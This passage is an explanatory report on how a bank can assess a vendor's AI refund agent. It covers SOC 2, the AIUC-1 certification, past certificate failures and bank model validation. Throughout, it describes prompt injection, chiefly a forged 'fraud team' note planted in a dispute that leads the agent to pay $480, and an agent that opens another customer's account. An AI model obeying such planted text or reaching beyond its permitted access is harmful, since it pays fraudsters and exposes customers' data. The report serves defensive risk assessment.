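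| STAR for AI | A provider's AI controls | Answers or audit evidence set against the AI Controls Matrix | The provider or an outside auditor | Depends on the type of assessment | Mainly controls, not rates of failure |

### What the refund agent's reports can show

Restricting staff access protects the bank from some of its worst possible losses. A vendor employee who could secretly raise the refund limit from $500 to $5,000 might cost the bank more in a night than a fraudster could in months. In a type 2 audit, the auditor can check who has permission to change the limit, whether a second person approved each sampled change, and whether the service logged the change.

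None of this would catch the forged note from the fraud team. An auditor could sample that $480 refund and still find no exception, because each control operated as the vendor described.

A SOC 2 report that covers processing integrity could come somewhat closer to showing how the agent behaves. The auditor might confirm that each refund the agent approves reaches the right account once and for the right amount. This would catch a technical fault that paid one approved $300 refund twice, but probably not an agent that approved the same $300 refund twice. If the vendor had promised to follow the bank's refund policy and reviewed 200 decisions a week against it, the auditor could test that review. The bank would then have indirect evidence about the agent's behaviour, and it should ask for the reviewers' error counts as well as the auditor's opinion.

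The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* advises customers to obtain a provider's audit report or certification and look for gaps relevant to their own use. For this bank, the obvious gap is the lack of a test in which someone plants instructions in disputes and counts how often the agent obeys them. The bank can ask the vendor for such a test or run one itself.

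### How well earlier certificates predicted safety

Website seals and card-security assessments have existed for much longer than AI agents, so there is some record of what happened to the people who relied on them. The most careful data concern seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without a seal.

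His test follows from Bayes' rule. Seeing a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if the certifier gives it to good sites more readily than to bad ones:

P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy)

Edelman studied about half a million of the most popular websites, drawn from a list by a large US internet provider. He judged their trustworthiness using data from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its automated systems visited sites, entered a different email address in each web form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on separate virtual computers to look for spyware. He then compared the results with the membership lists of two certifiers.

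TRUSTe, the better known of these, failed the test. Of its 924 certified sites in the sample, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without its seal. In terms of the rule above, TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

Certified sites tend to be more complex, with forms and downloads that give them more chances to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, so Edelman also compared only sites with such features. TRUSTe's still did significantly worse. He attributed this to adverse selection, in which dubious companies have the most to gain from a seal and a lax certifier grants it. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' self-assessments. According to its own published reports, it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded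 that none required any member to change its practices.

BBBOnLine, the other certifier, did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy, compared with the seven expected at the general rate. Edelman reports that industry sources credited its more detailed checks on applicants. This is only weak evidence for certification, because the difference wasn't statistically significant, and among complex sites the estimate was in the opposite direction, though also not significant. BBBOnLine's thoroughness also seems to have limited its growth. It had a backlog of applicants, reported issuing only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

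The firms that displayed seals may have gained more from them than their visitors did. Edelman cites research by Baye and Morgan, which found that merchants with seals on comparison-shopping sites could charge higher prices without losing customers. This shows what buyers believed about the merchants, but not whether those beliefs were correct.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, that every certified site had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor was sometimes too harsh. It also said that one of the four bad examples Edelman had named was never certified and appeared on its customer list because of a database error. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

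Harsh ratings alone wouldn't explain the gap, since SiteAdvisor rated both groups. TRUSTe's point about the seal's purpose is stronger. Its privacy programme set rules on disclosing the use of personal data but didn't restrict email volume or bundled spyware, both of which SiteAdvisor counted against a site. A site could therefore follow TRUSTe's rules and still do things its visitors hated, and the bank has a similar problem if it treats a security report as evidence of correct refunds. The worse-than-average result is more of a warning about self-assessments. It may not carry over to SOC 2, because a SOC 2 auditor tests controls instead of relying mainly on the vendor's answers.

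### Breaches after PCI assessments

Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for more than 250,000 merchants, had passed several PCI assessments when thieves stole card data from it. The weakness was in eight-year-old code for a web form. According to Cheney, the thieves used SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the system runs them. Prompt injection is similar, since in both cases a system treats an outsider's text as an instruction. The thieves broke into the corporate network in late 2007, spent almost six months trying to reach the separate payment network, and installed software there that copied card details as they passed through.

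An assessor found Heartland compliant in April 2008, and the company reported the breach in January 2009, according to Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009). If Cheney's dates are right, the thieves were already inside the corporate network when the assessor made that finding. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, called the audits "of no value whatsoever" in an interview that SAP published in *We all have lessons to learn from the Heartland data breach* (2009). He was milder at a Philadelphia Fed workshop, where he called compliance a minimum standard and recommended that audits have a wide scope, because the thieves had entered through a network separate from the one that handled payments.

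The interval was even shorter at the retailer Target. It was certified in September 2013, and intruders reportedly entered its network on 12 November, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press coverage and expert analyses. The intruders used login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took data from about 40 million payment cards. Target's security software raised urgent alerts as the intruders installed their programs, but its security team did not react. Target later reported costs of $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

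The card industry answered that the companies had stopped complying. Two months after Heartland's announcement, Visa (2009) quoted its chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, as saying that "no compromised entity to date has been found to be in compliance" at the time of its breach. She called the yearly validation a minimum requirement and said that true compliance takes continuous effort. Visa had by then removed Heartland from its list of compliant providers, as Heartland's annual report, quoted in *Heartland's annual report to SEC reveals more investigations* (2009), confirms. Target faced a similar dispute. It reported in its *Form 10-Q* (2014), a quarterly report to investors, that an independent assessor had found its own card network compliant in the fall of 2013, but that an investigator working for the payment card networks claimed it was not compliant when the breach happened.

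The flaw in Heartland's web form was there during several assessments, so either the assessors missed a breach of the standard or a company could meet the standard with the flaw in place. Security analysts quoted in *An open letter to Heartland CEO Robert Carr* (Dissent, 2009) took the industry's side, arguing that somebody can leave a bank's vault unlocked the day after an auditor inspects it. This argument is fair to assessors when security lapses after an assessment, but it does not explain Heartland very well.

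Finextra's *PCI compliance through the looking glass* called Visa's argument "a clever get-out". Visa's claim is also hard to disprove, because PCI DSS contains many detailed requirements and an investigator who knows how a theft happened has a good chance of finding one that the company had not met.

PCI assessments may still be useful. Two large breaches don't show how often assessed companies lose data, and assessors may have prevented many thefts by making companies fix security problems beforehand. Edelman could count untrustworthy sites both with and without a seal, but a similar study of PCI DSS would need comparable companies that handle cards without having to comply. Few exist, because the card networks impose the standard on everyone.

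But even if Visa was right about every breach, its defence does little to reassure a bank that relies on the document. Target's assessment was at most two and a half months old when the intruders broke in. If compliance can lapse that quickly, the bank needs current evidence from the refund agent's vendor, such as recent access reviews, the latest penetration test and proof that somebody responds to the alarms.

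## Certificates for the agent itself: AIUC-1 and similar schemes

AIUC-1 comes closer than a security report to what the bank wants to know, because testers attack the vendor's agent before the vendor is certified. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed American startup, launched the standard in 2025. Its founders are Rune Kvist, an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of the AI safety research organisation METR, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*.

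The certificate has begun to reach financial software. BlackLine, whose customers are mostly corporate finance departments, says it is the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn it (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

### What the standard requires

AIUC included the requirements from its 15 July 2026 release in its response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation. The 51 requirements are grouped into six domains, and ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, counts 130 detailed controls under them.

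- Data and privacy: 8 requirements, including limits on the data an agent can reach and barriers between one customer's data and another's.
- Security: 10 requirements, including outside tests with prompt injection and measures to stop unauthorised actions.
- Safety: 12 requirements, including a list of the agent's risks, tests before release, and outside tests for harmful or out-of-scope output.
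- Reliability: 4 requirements, on invented answers and unsafe use of tools.
- Accountability: 15 requirements, mostly for plans, records and named owners.
- Society: 2 requirements, on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

A vendor doesn't have to meet all 51 requirements, because some apply only to certain kinds of agent and some are optional. In its response, AIUC treats at least five as optional: flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007), monitoring the agent across its risk categories (C008), letting users intervene in real time (C009), running a quality management system (E013), and keeping transparency documents (E017). A bank would surely want the first three for an agent that pays refunds, so it should ask which optional requirements the vendor chose to meet.

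AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so the list of requirements changes. The compliance-software vendor Aguardic describes an earlier release with 49 requirements, in which all data and privacy requirements were mandatory but only some security requirements were. Two vendors with AIUC-1 certificates may therefore have met different requirements.

### Who does the work

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The outside auditor checks the vendor's controls and sends a report to AIUC.

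The cybersecurity executive Zeltser concludes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1's status as a standard rests on AIUC's own authority. For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, a separate accreditation body judges the certifier.

Schellman, an American audit firm, was the first accredited auditor. BSI carries out the Operational Controls Audit, which covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). The accounting firm Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, and full accreditation after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service (Sensiba, 2026). Watching auditors at work is a sensible check that traditional accreditation bodies also use. But AIUC depends on these firms to deliver its product, so it has some reason not to be too strict with them.

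### From scoping to quarterly retests

The certification process takes most organisations about four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. The parties first agree which agents the assessment will cover. Companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, meaning those that have the most autonomy, handle the most sensitive data or would have the worst consequences if they failed.

Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so at this stage the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify, and also chooses the tools, data flows and deployment context. (AIUC did propose a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary.) The refund agent's vendor might submit its standard demonstration version, which connects to a mock account system and has a $100 refund limit.

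AIUC's team then compares the vendor's policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures with the requirements, and helps the vendor address any gaps. AIUC itself later decides whether the result deserves a certificate. The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifying bodies from combining advice and certification in this way.

AIUC then runs the technical tests. It might send the agent 400 invented disputes, each containing a planted instruction such as the forged note from the fraud team. Suppose the agent follows 12 of these instructions and pays. The vendor changes its software to strip out text that imitates internal messages, AIUC repeats the tests, and the agent follows 2.

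The auditor meanwhile examines how the vendor runs the agent. Sensiba describes a review of production code, configuration and logs, which gives better evidence than a written policy. If the policy limits refunds to $100, the auditor can check the refund code for that limit and the logs for any larger refund. The auditor's final report goes to AIUC, which reviews all the material and issues the certificate.

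Auditors review the controls again each year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. The quarterly tests are an advantage over a type 2 SOC 2 report, which may be a year old before a bank sees a newer one. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest. AIUC also recommends new tests after certain changes to an agent, such as a new model or a higher payment limit.

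### How many tests, and what counts as passing

The advertised number of tests varies. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) gives more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, TecnoAndroid gives nearly 5,000, and Sensiba says only that there are thousands. An anonymous wiki, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, gives "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios" for the automation company UiPath, which was certified in March 2026. These figures may all be right, since the number could depend on the agent, and a single scenario might produce several simulated conversations. But the certificate doesn't always mean 5,000 tests, so the bank should ask how many this vendor's agent went through.

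It should also ask what the tests covered. The simulations ElevenLabs went through were spread over all six domains, so perhaps only a small share of a typical set involves payments. A test that tries to make the refund agent talk about politics counts towards the 5,000 but doesn't show whether the agent will pay a forged claim.

According to TecnoAndroid, AI systems help run the tests and analyse the results, and people make the final check. Automation is probably the only affordable way to test every quarter. But a bank should ask how many results a person reviewed, because an AI grader could mistake a wrong refund for a reasonable one.

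AIUC's published requirements call for third-party tests at least every three months, and the controls under them call for qualified assessors and records of the results and repairs. The requirements set no pass mark, such as a maximum share of failed tests, and don't define a failure.

The definition can change the result a lot. Suppose AIUC sends three messages in each of its 400 test disputes, and in 12 disputes the agent resists twice and pays after the third message. The agent's failure rate is 3% if counted by dispute and 1% if counted by message. A harder case is an agent that tries to send a $900 refund that the payment system blocks, because no money moves but the agent still behaved badly.

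With a failure rate, the bank could at least roughly estimate its losses. If fraudsters submitted 1,000 disputes a month like the ones in the test, asking for $480 each, an agent that obeyed 3% of them would pay out $14,400 a month. At the second round's rate of 2 in 400, it would pay out $2,400. The bank might accept the second agent and reject the first, but it can't tell from a certificate which one it is buying.

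The standard does mention one performance figure, in requirement E004, which covers who must approve changes. AIUC's example of a change that needs approval is one that moves the agent's evaluation score by 10% in either direction. That threshold would be far too loose for a refund agent. An agent that handled 98.6% of disputes correctly could fall to about 89% before reaching it, and the bank's wrong decisions would rise from 2,800 a month to about 22,000. The 10% figure is only an example, and a careful vendor would choose a smaller one.

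### AIUC's example of an unauthorised refund

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC works through a hypothetical case very similar to this bank's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The controls are meant to restrict the agent to approved tools, within the authority and transaction limits given to it. AIUC lists four controls under requirement D003, which restricts unsafe tool calls, and one test under D004. A tool call is a request from the agent to another program, such as the one that issues refunds.

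| Control or test | Evidence it produces | What an assessor could check for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1, tool authorisation and validation | The configuration that lists permitted tools and checks each request | The agent can call the refund tool but not the wire-transfer tool, and can refund only the account in the dispute |
| D003.2, rate or transaction limits | The limits as set in the software | The payment system refuses a refund of $501 |
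| D003.3, tool-call records | Logs of the agent's requests | The log of each refund has the amount, account and time |
| D003.4, human approval of sensitive actions (supplemental) | The approval procedure and its records | Refunds above $500 wait for a member of staff |
| D004.1, outside test of tool calls | A report on attempts to make the agent misuse its tools | Testers ask for forbidden refunds and other customers' data, and record what the agent does |

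These controls work best when ordinary software enforces them outside the AI model. A fraudster may persuade the agent that a $5,000 refund is justified, but the payment system will reject it if a $500 limit is written into its code. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the fraudster may talk the agent out of it. Knowing which kind of limit the vendor has is very useful to the bank, and an auditor can find out by reading the configuration.

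A limit per refund does not stop a customer from splitting a large claim into smaller ones, so the bank also needs a limit per disputed charge. D003 does not specifically require one.

The test can find failures that the first four items cannot. Testers under D004.1 try things that no customer has tried yet, and may find that the agent can reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one. The configuration shows only what the vendor meant to forbid, and the logs show only what has happened so far.

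Both of the invented bank's earlier failures are hard for these controls to catch, because neither payment broke a permission. D003.1 and D003.2 would have allowed the $480 payment on the forged note, and D003.3 would have recorded it. B001, a separate requirement covering prompt injection, might have exposed the weakness if the testers had tried something similar.

The double refund of $300 is harder to catch because nobody attacked the agent. Requirement C012 is the most likely to catch it, because it calls for outside tests of any extra high-risk outputs in the vendor's own list of risks, but only if duplicate refunds are on that list. The bank can ask the vendor to add them. It can also ask for a rule in the payment system that allows only one refund per charge, which would have blocked the second refund regardless of what the agent did.

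AIUC's illustration ends with a report that records the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs and retests, the remaining risk and the conditions of approval. The financial institution then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A bank should receive a report like this, which contains far more than a certificate does. However, AIUC presents it as an example of good practice, not as something every certified vendor gives its customers.

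### Requirements that documents can satisfy

Only six of the 51 requirements are for third-party testing. These tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks the vendor itself has listed, invented answers and tool calls. Many of the other requirements are for documents, such as written plans for a security breach, a harmful output and a costly invented answer, and a record of where the vendor processes data.

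Sources disagree about how much of the safety domain a vendor can satisfy with documents. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, includes safety among the domains that require adversarial tests. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements, which involve more judgement. Both can be right, because the safety domain includes three outside tests as well as requirements that call for a document, such as a list of risks. Zeltser's warning is supported by the two society requirements, under which the vendor must "implement or document" guardrails.

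If the agent starts paying every claim at 2 a.m., a written plan that names the person who can switch it off may save the bank a lot of money. But an auditor who has only read the plan doesn't know whether that person will answer the phone.

### What the buyer gets to see

The published requirements don't oblige a vendor to show customers its test results. AIUC merged its separate requirement to share transparency reports into E017, which is optional. Under other controls, vendors should restrict access to their adversarial test records (B001) and limit public disclosure of system configurations and performance metrics (B003).

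This is reasonable, because a report that listed the two forged notes that still worked would show people how to commit fraud. But the vendor can remove the exact wording and still tell the bank how many attacks of each kind AIUC tried, how many succeeded, and which weaknesses remain. If the bank needs more detail, it can sign a confidentiality agreement. A vendor that won't share even the totals is asking the bank to rely on a pass mark the bank hasn't seen.

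### Whether the certified agent is the bank's agent

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing only an agent's foundation model, the general-purpose AI model it is built on, "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". AIUC wants assessors to examine the complete system, including its instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, limits and points of human approval.

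The same argument applies to an AIUC-1 certificate if the version the vendor had tested differs from the one the bank uses. In the example, the demonstration version had an imitation account system and a $100 limit, while the bank's version has a real account system, a $500 limit and the bank's own refund policy. AIUC's tests may have shown that the demonstration version resists most forged notes, and the bank's version probably keeps some of that resistance. But the tests can't have shown whether the bank connected its version to the right accounts.

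ElevenLabs' platform powers over three million voice agents at its customers' businesses, according to AIUC. These agents presumably have different instructions and tools, and a few thousand simulations cannot have covered each of them. The claim in AIUC's announcement that the tests "proved the robustness" of the product is therefore too strong. The tests may have shown that the shared platform is robust in the configurations AIUC tried, but each customer still has to check what it built on top.

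Zeltser advises buyers to identify the exact agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered. He warns that if the scope is vague, the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses. The bank buying the refund agent could compare the certified configuration with its own and treat every difference as untested. It could also ask the vendor to have AIUC test a copy of the bank's installation, which would cost more but would largely solve the problem.

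AIUC would probably agree with much of this. In its response, it distinguishes certification, which ordinarily indicates conformity with set criteria, from "deployment-specific assurance", which assesses whether the controls on a particular deployment are suitable and working. It adds that neither guarantees safety or relieves the financial institution of its responsibility.

### One company in several roles

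AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and has an insurance business that depends on them. The main objection, made by Zack Korman and reported by Zeltser, is that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC writes a demanding standard or fails many applicants, it sells fewer certificates and has fewer agents to insure.

Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where the companies that issue debt pay the agencies that rate it. This contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Unlike a rating agency, AIUC also helps applicants prepare. Its investors will expect growth, and TecnoAndroid reports that the company has raised about €47 million, including some €34 million in the latest round.

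AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This is a stronger answer than an ordinary certifying body can offer. If AIUC certified an agent that obeyed forged notes, and then had to pay for the resulting refunds, it would soon improve its tests.

The strength of this answer depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. In its announcement about ElevenLabs, AIUC says that "leading insurers" offer the policy, so other companies seem to carry at least part of the risk. According to *AIUC-1 explained*, an article on the careers site PowerToFly, the insurance runs through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. That article isn't a strong source, though, and AIUC's share of the risk remains unclear.

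If other companies carry most of the risk, the incentive is much weaker than the founders suggest. In a hypothetical arrangement, another insurer sells a policy for $100,000 and pays AIUC a $15,000 commission, plus $5,000 if claims stay low. The insurer would pay the full cost of a $2 million claim. AIUC would lose the $5,000 and perhaps some future business, but it would keep the $15,000.

AIUC could still argue that insurers will make it keep its tests rigorous, since they pay the claims and can stop working with it if the tests are poor. I think this argument is better than the founders' own, but it also has gaps. An insurer can protect itself by charging more, capping payouts or excluding certain claims, none of which makes the agent safer. The adviser Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, sensibly tells company directors to ask who insures a vendor's agent and what the insurer excluded.

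The exclusions could matter a great deal for the refund agent. Duplicate refunds of $300 may each fall below the amount the policyholder must cover itself. The insurer would then lose nothing however often they happened, and would have no financial reason to want better tests for them. It would care much more about a rare disaster, such as the agent leaking a million customers' records.

Firms such as Schellman and Sensiba audit the controls but don't pay claims on the insurance policies. PowerToFly confuses the auditor with the insurer when it writes that the insurance gives the auditor "real skin in the game." The auditors have the same incentives as any auditor chosen by its client, and Zeltser worries that competition for repeat business could make them less careful, as he says it has with SOC reports.

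AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and recommended that institutions remain free to use other frameworks. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". If every bank buys agents that passed the same tests, and those tests include nothing like the forged note, the banks will all have the same weakness even though their agents are certified.

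None of this shows that AIUC's tests are lax. The best evidence either way would come from comparing losses from certified and uncertified agents, as Edelman compared websites with and without seals. The insurers should eventually have some of the data. Until they publish it, a bank has to judge the tests by their contents.

### The AICPA's combined offering and TrustX for Finance

In October 2026, the AICPA, which publishes the rules for SOC 2, joined AIUC to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the offering as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

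The combination makes sense for the refund agent because the SOC 2 part could show whether a former employee can still edit the agent's instructions, and the AIUC-1 part could show how often the agent follows instructions from a stranger. "Comprehensive" overstates the coverage, since both parts can still leave out the bank's own configuration and the staff who approve large refunds. The AICPA's involvement doesn't by itself remove the conflict of interest if AIUC continues to run the tests.

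The Cloud Security Alliance lets companies add AIUC-1 certification to their entries in its STAR registry. According to Sensiba, the Alliance helped develop AIUC-1, so the listing is not an independent endorsement.

The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit organisation, has announced TrustX for Finance, a scheme for financial firms. Such a scheme could include tests that a general standard leaves to the vendor, such as tests for duplicate refunds or split claims, but a bank cannot tell from an announcement whether TrustX does. Before giving a TrustX document any weight, the bank should ask for the full list of requirements, the name of whoever runs the tests, and the results for the agent it intends to buy. If the agent was not tested, the bank should treat the document as evidence about the vendor's management, as it would an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

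## Independent model validation in banks

Long before anyone sold AI certificates, banks had their own staff check the models they used to grant loans, spot fraud and estimate losses. In model validation, people who did not build a model review whether it is sound and fit for its intended use. Validators can usually examine the model as the bank will run it, which few outside auditors do, and in many banks they can stop its launch.

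In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. In 2011, it and the Federal Reserve published much broader guidance, known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks responded by spending heavily on periodic validations, documentation and organisational structures for model risk, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Some of this went beyond what regulators had intended, especially at small banks. Still, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, told the White House's science office that applying the guidance more broadly could build public trust in AI across financial services.

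### Who challenges the model

Banks usually divide responsibility for a model among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. At the hypothetical bank, the card-disputes department owns the refund agent, decides what to use it for and is accountable for the results. The risk function, which includes the validators, challenges the department's claim that the agent works. Internal audit checks whether the other two groups did their jobs.

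Internal auditors generally don't repeat the validation, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7. They would check whether the validators tested the refund agent before launch, whether the tests were rigorous, and whether the department fixed the reported faults, but they would not run another 600 test disputes through the agent.

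The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need to understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. The last condition is easy to neglect. A validator may discover that an AI refund agent pays some claims twice, but the finding does little to help customers or the bank if the head of card disputes can launch the agent anyway.

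"Independent" has a narrower meaning here than in an outside audit, because the validators work for the same bank as the people whose models they review. The Federal Reserve says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on who reports to whom. That is true up to a point, but a validator whose bonus depends on the model launching on time will find it hard to be rigorous. However, a bank's validators have no reason to please the vendor, and they can see the bank's accounts, logs and refund policy.

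### From design to decision

A validation of a credit-scoring model, which estimates how likely an applicant is to default, goes roughly as follows:

1. **Conceptual soundness.** The validators examine the model's design and assumptions. They might ask why the developers expect the number of recent loan applications to predict default, and what else they tried.
2. **Data.** They compare the loans used to build the model with the loans it will score. A model built on homeowners in their forties may do badly on students.
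3. **Outcomes.** They compare predictions with what borrowers later did.
4. **Limits on use.** They state where the evidence stops. The bank might use the model for credit cards up to $10,000 but not for mortgages. Even an accurate model can be risky if the bank misuses it.
5. **Monitoring.** They decide which figures the business must report after launch, and which results should lead to a new review.
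6. **Decision.** They approve the model, approve it with conditions or refuse it.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent need may justify using a model before validation, in which case the bank should tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as closer monitoring.

### Testing a credit score against defaults

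Suppose the bank approved 10,000 card customers in January 2025 and the model put each of them in one of four risk bands. A year later the validators count the defaults.

| Band | Customers | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 22 |
| B | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 57 |
| C | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 108 |
| D | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 171 |

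The validators can test two properties, which Moody's *From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2* calls discriminatory power and level accuracy. Discriminatory power is the ability to tell risky customers from safe ones. If the validators randomly pick one customer who defaulted and one who didn't, the defaulter will be in the riskier band about 81% of the time (counting a tie as half). A model that ranked customers at random would score 50%, so this one ranks them fairly well.

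Level accuracy concerns whether the predicted rates are right. Bands A to C are close, but band D had 51 more defaults than the model predicted. If each customer in band D defaulted independently with a probability of 12%, the standard deviation of the count would be

√(1,000 × 0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 10.3

The actual count is therefore about five standard deviations too high, and chance alone is a poor explanation. A recession could explain it better, since it makes many customers default together. If the bank loses $4,000 on each default, the error cost it about $204,000. The validators might approve the model for bands A to C and have the developers correct the estimate for band D.

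This is strong evidence because it rests on whether borrowers repaid, regardless of what the developers, the vendor or the validators believed. But the validators had to wait a year for it, and they learned nothing about the applicants the bank rejected, some of whom would have repaid. Developers can shorten the wait by testing the model on old loans from a period they did not use to build it, but those loans may not resemble next year's.

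### Validating the refund agent

The refund agent has no equally clear test. Suppose a customer disputes a $120 hotel charge. One experienced clerk might refund it at once, another might ask for the booking confirmation, and a third might contact the hotel first. The bank's policy could allow all three, so the validators can't mark the agent wrong just because it handled the case differently from the original clerk.

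A correct payment can also hide bad behaviour. The agent might open the account of another customer with the same surname and read their bank records before noticing its mistake and refunding the right person.

Validators can catch an agent that exceeds its limits by writing rules that software can check against the agent's logs. For example, an agent that handles disputed charges may open only the account in dispute, may refund each charge only once, and must pass any refund above $500 to staff. The OCC has suggested a similar approach to its examiners. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the agency says a bank may state an agent's boundaries "in terms that can be tested", and that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

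Rules can't establish whether the hotel customer deserved her money, so a person has to judge. The validators could run 600 closed disputes through a copy of the bank's installation and have two senior clerks separately decide whether each outcome was acceptable. Suppose the clerks disagree about 48 outcomes and both reject 11 of the other 552. If the validators accept all 48 disputed outcomes, the agent's error rate is 1.8%, or about 3,700 wrong decisions a month at the bank's volume. If they reject all 48, it is 9.8%, or about 19,700 a month. More test cases would not remove this uncertainty, because the bank hasn't clearly defined a correct refund. The validators may do more good by sending the 48 cases back to the card-disputes department and asking it to write a better policy.

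The bank learns some real outcomes later, for example when a merchant proves that the customer received the goods or a customer complains that the agent turned down a valid claim. But this evidence is lopsided. A customer who receives $300 too much has little reason to report it, and the bank may not bother to pursue a $40 claim with the merchant. The missing cases resemble the rejected applicants in credit scoring, except that the bank may never get a reliable answer even for many of the claims the agent paid.

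The vendor can make validation harder still by refusing to show the validators its instructions to the agent, and it may know little about the data behind a model that it buys from another company. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text attached to the new letter, acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods as proprietary. It still describes sound practice as understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance, monitoring its results, and evaluating any changes made to fit the bank. This advice was written for conventional models but applies quite well to agents. For example, the refund policy that the bank gives the agent is a change made to fit the bank.

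When validators cannot study how a model works, they can compare its results with another model's. For example, a simple program might approve any claim under $50 from a customer with no disputes in the past year and send all other claims to staff. The validators could run this program on the same 600 disputes and examine the cases where it and the agent differ. They can also study the parts of the design that the vendor doesn't control, such as the agent's permissions and the bank's payment system. If they find that the agent relies on its reading of a conversation to determine whether it has already paid, they can make a limit of one refund per charge a condition of approval without seeing the vendor's code.

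If the vendor discloses too little for even this, the validators can reject the agent or limit it to recommending refunds while staff make the payments. An auditor who examines the vendor for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot block or limit the bank's use of the agent.

### SR 26-2 and its exclusion of agents

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though smaller banks may also need it if they rely on many complex models or do unusual business.

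Under the guidance, the amount of work depends on the model's risk, which a bank judges by the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. A model that forecasts call-centre staffing may need little more than an inventory entry and occasional performance checks. A credit score used to decide billions of dollars of lending needs a full validation. The refund agent would count as high-risk, since it could in principle pay out up to $100 million a month (200,000 disputes at $500 each).

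But the guidance does not cover the refund agent. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agent would have fit the guidance poorly anyway, because the agencies define a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and the agent mainly produces messages and payments. If the agent uses a conventional fraud score before it pays a refund, the guidance covers the score but not what the agent does with it.

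The same footnote says that a bank's risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for anything the guidance leaves out, so the bank still has to decide how to check the agent. Commentators disagree about how helpful this is. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about agents on their own. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the agencies excluded these systems because the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, not necessarily because banks can stop governing them.

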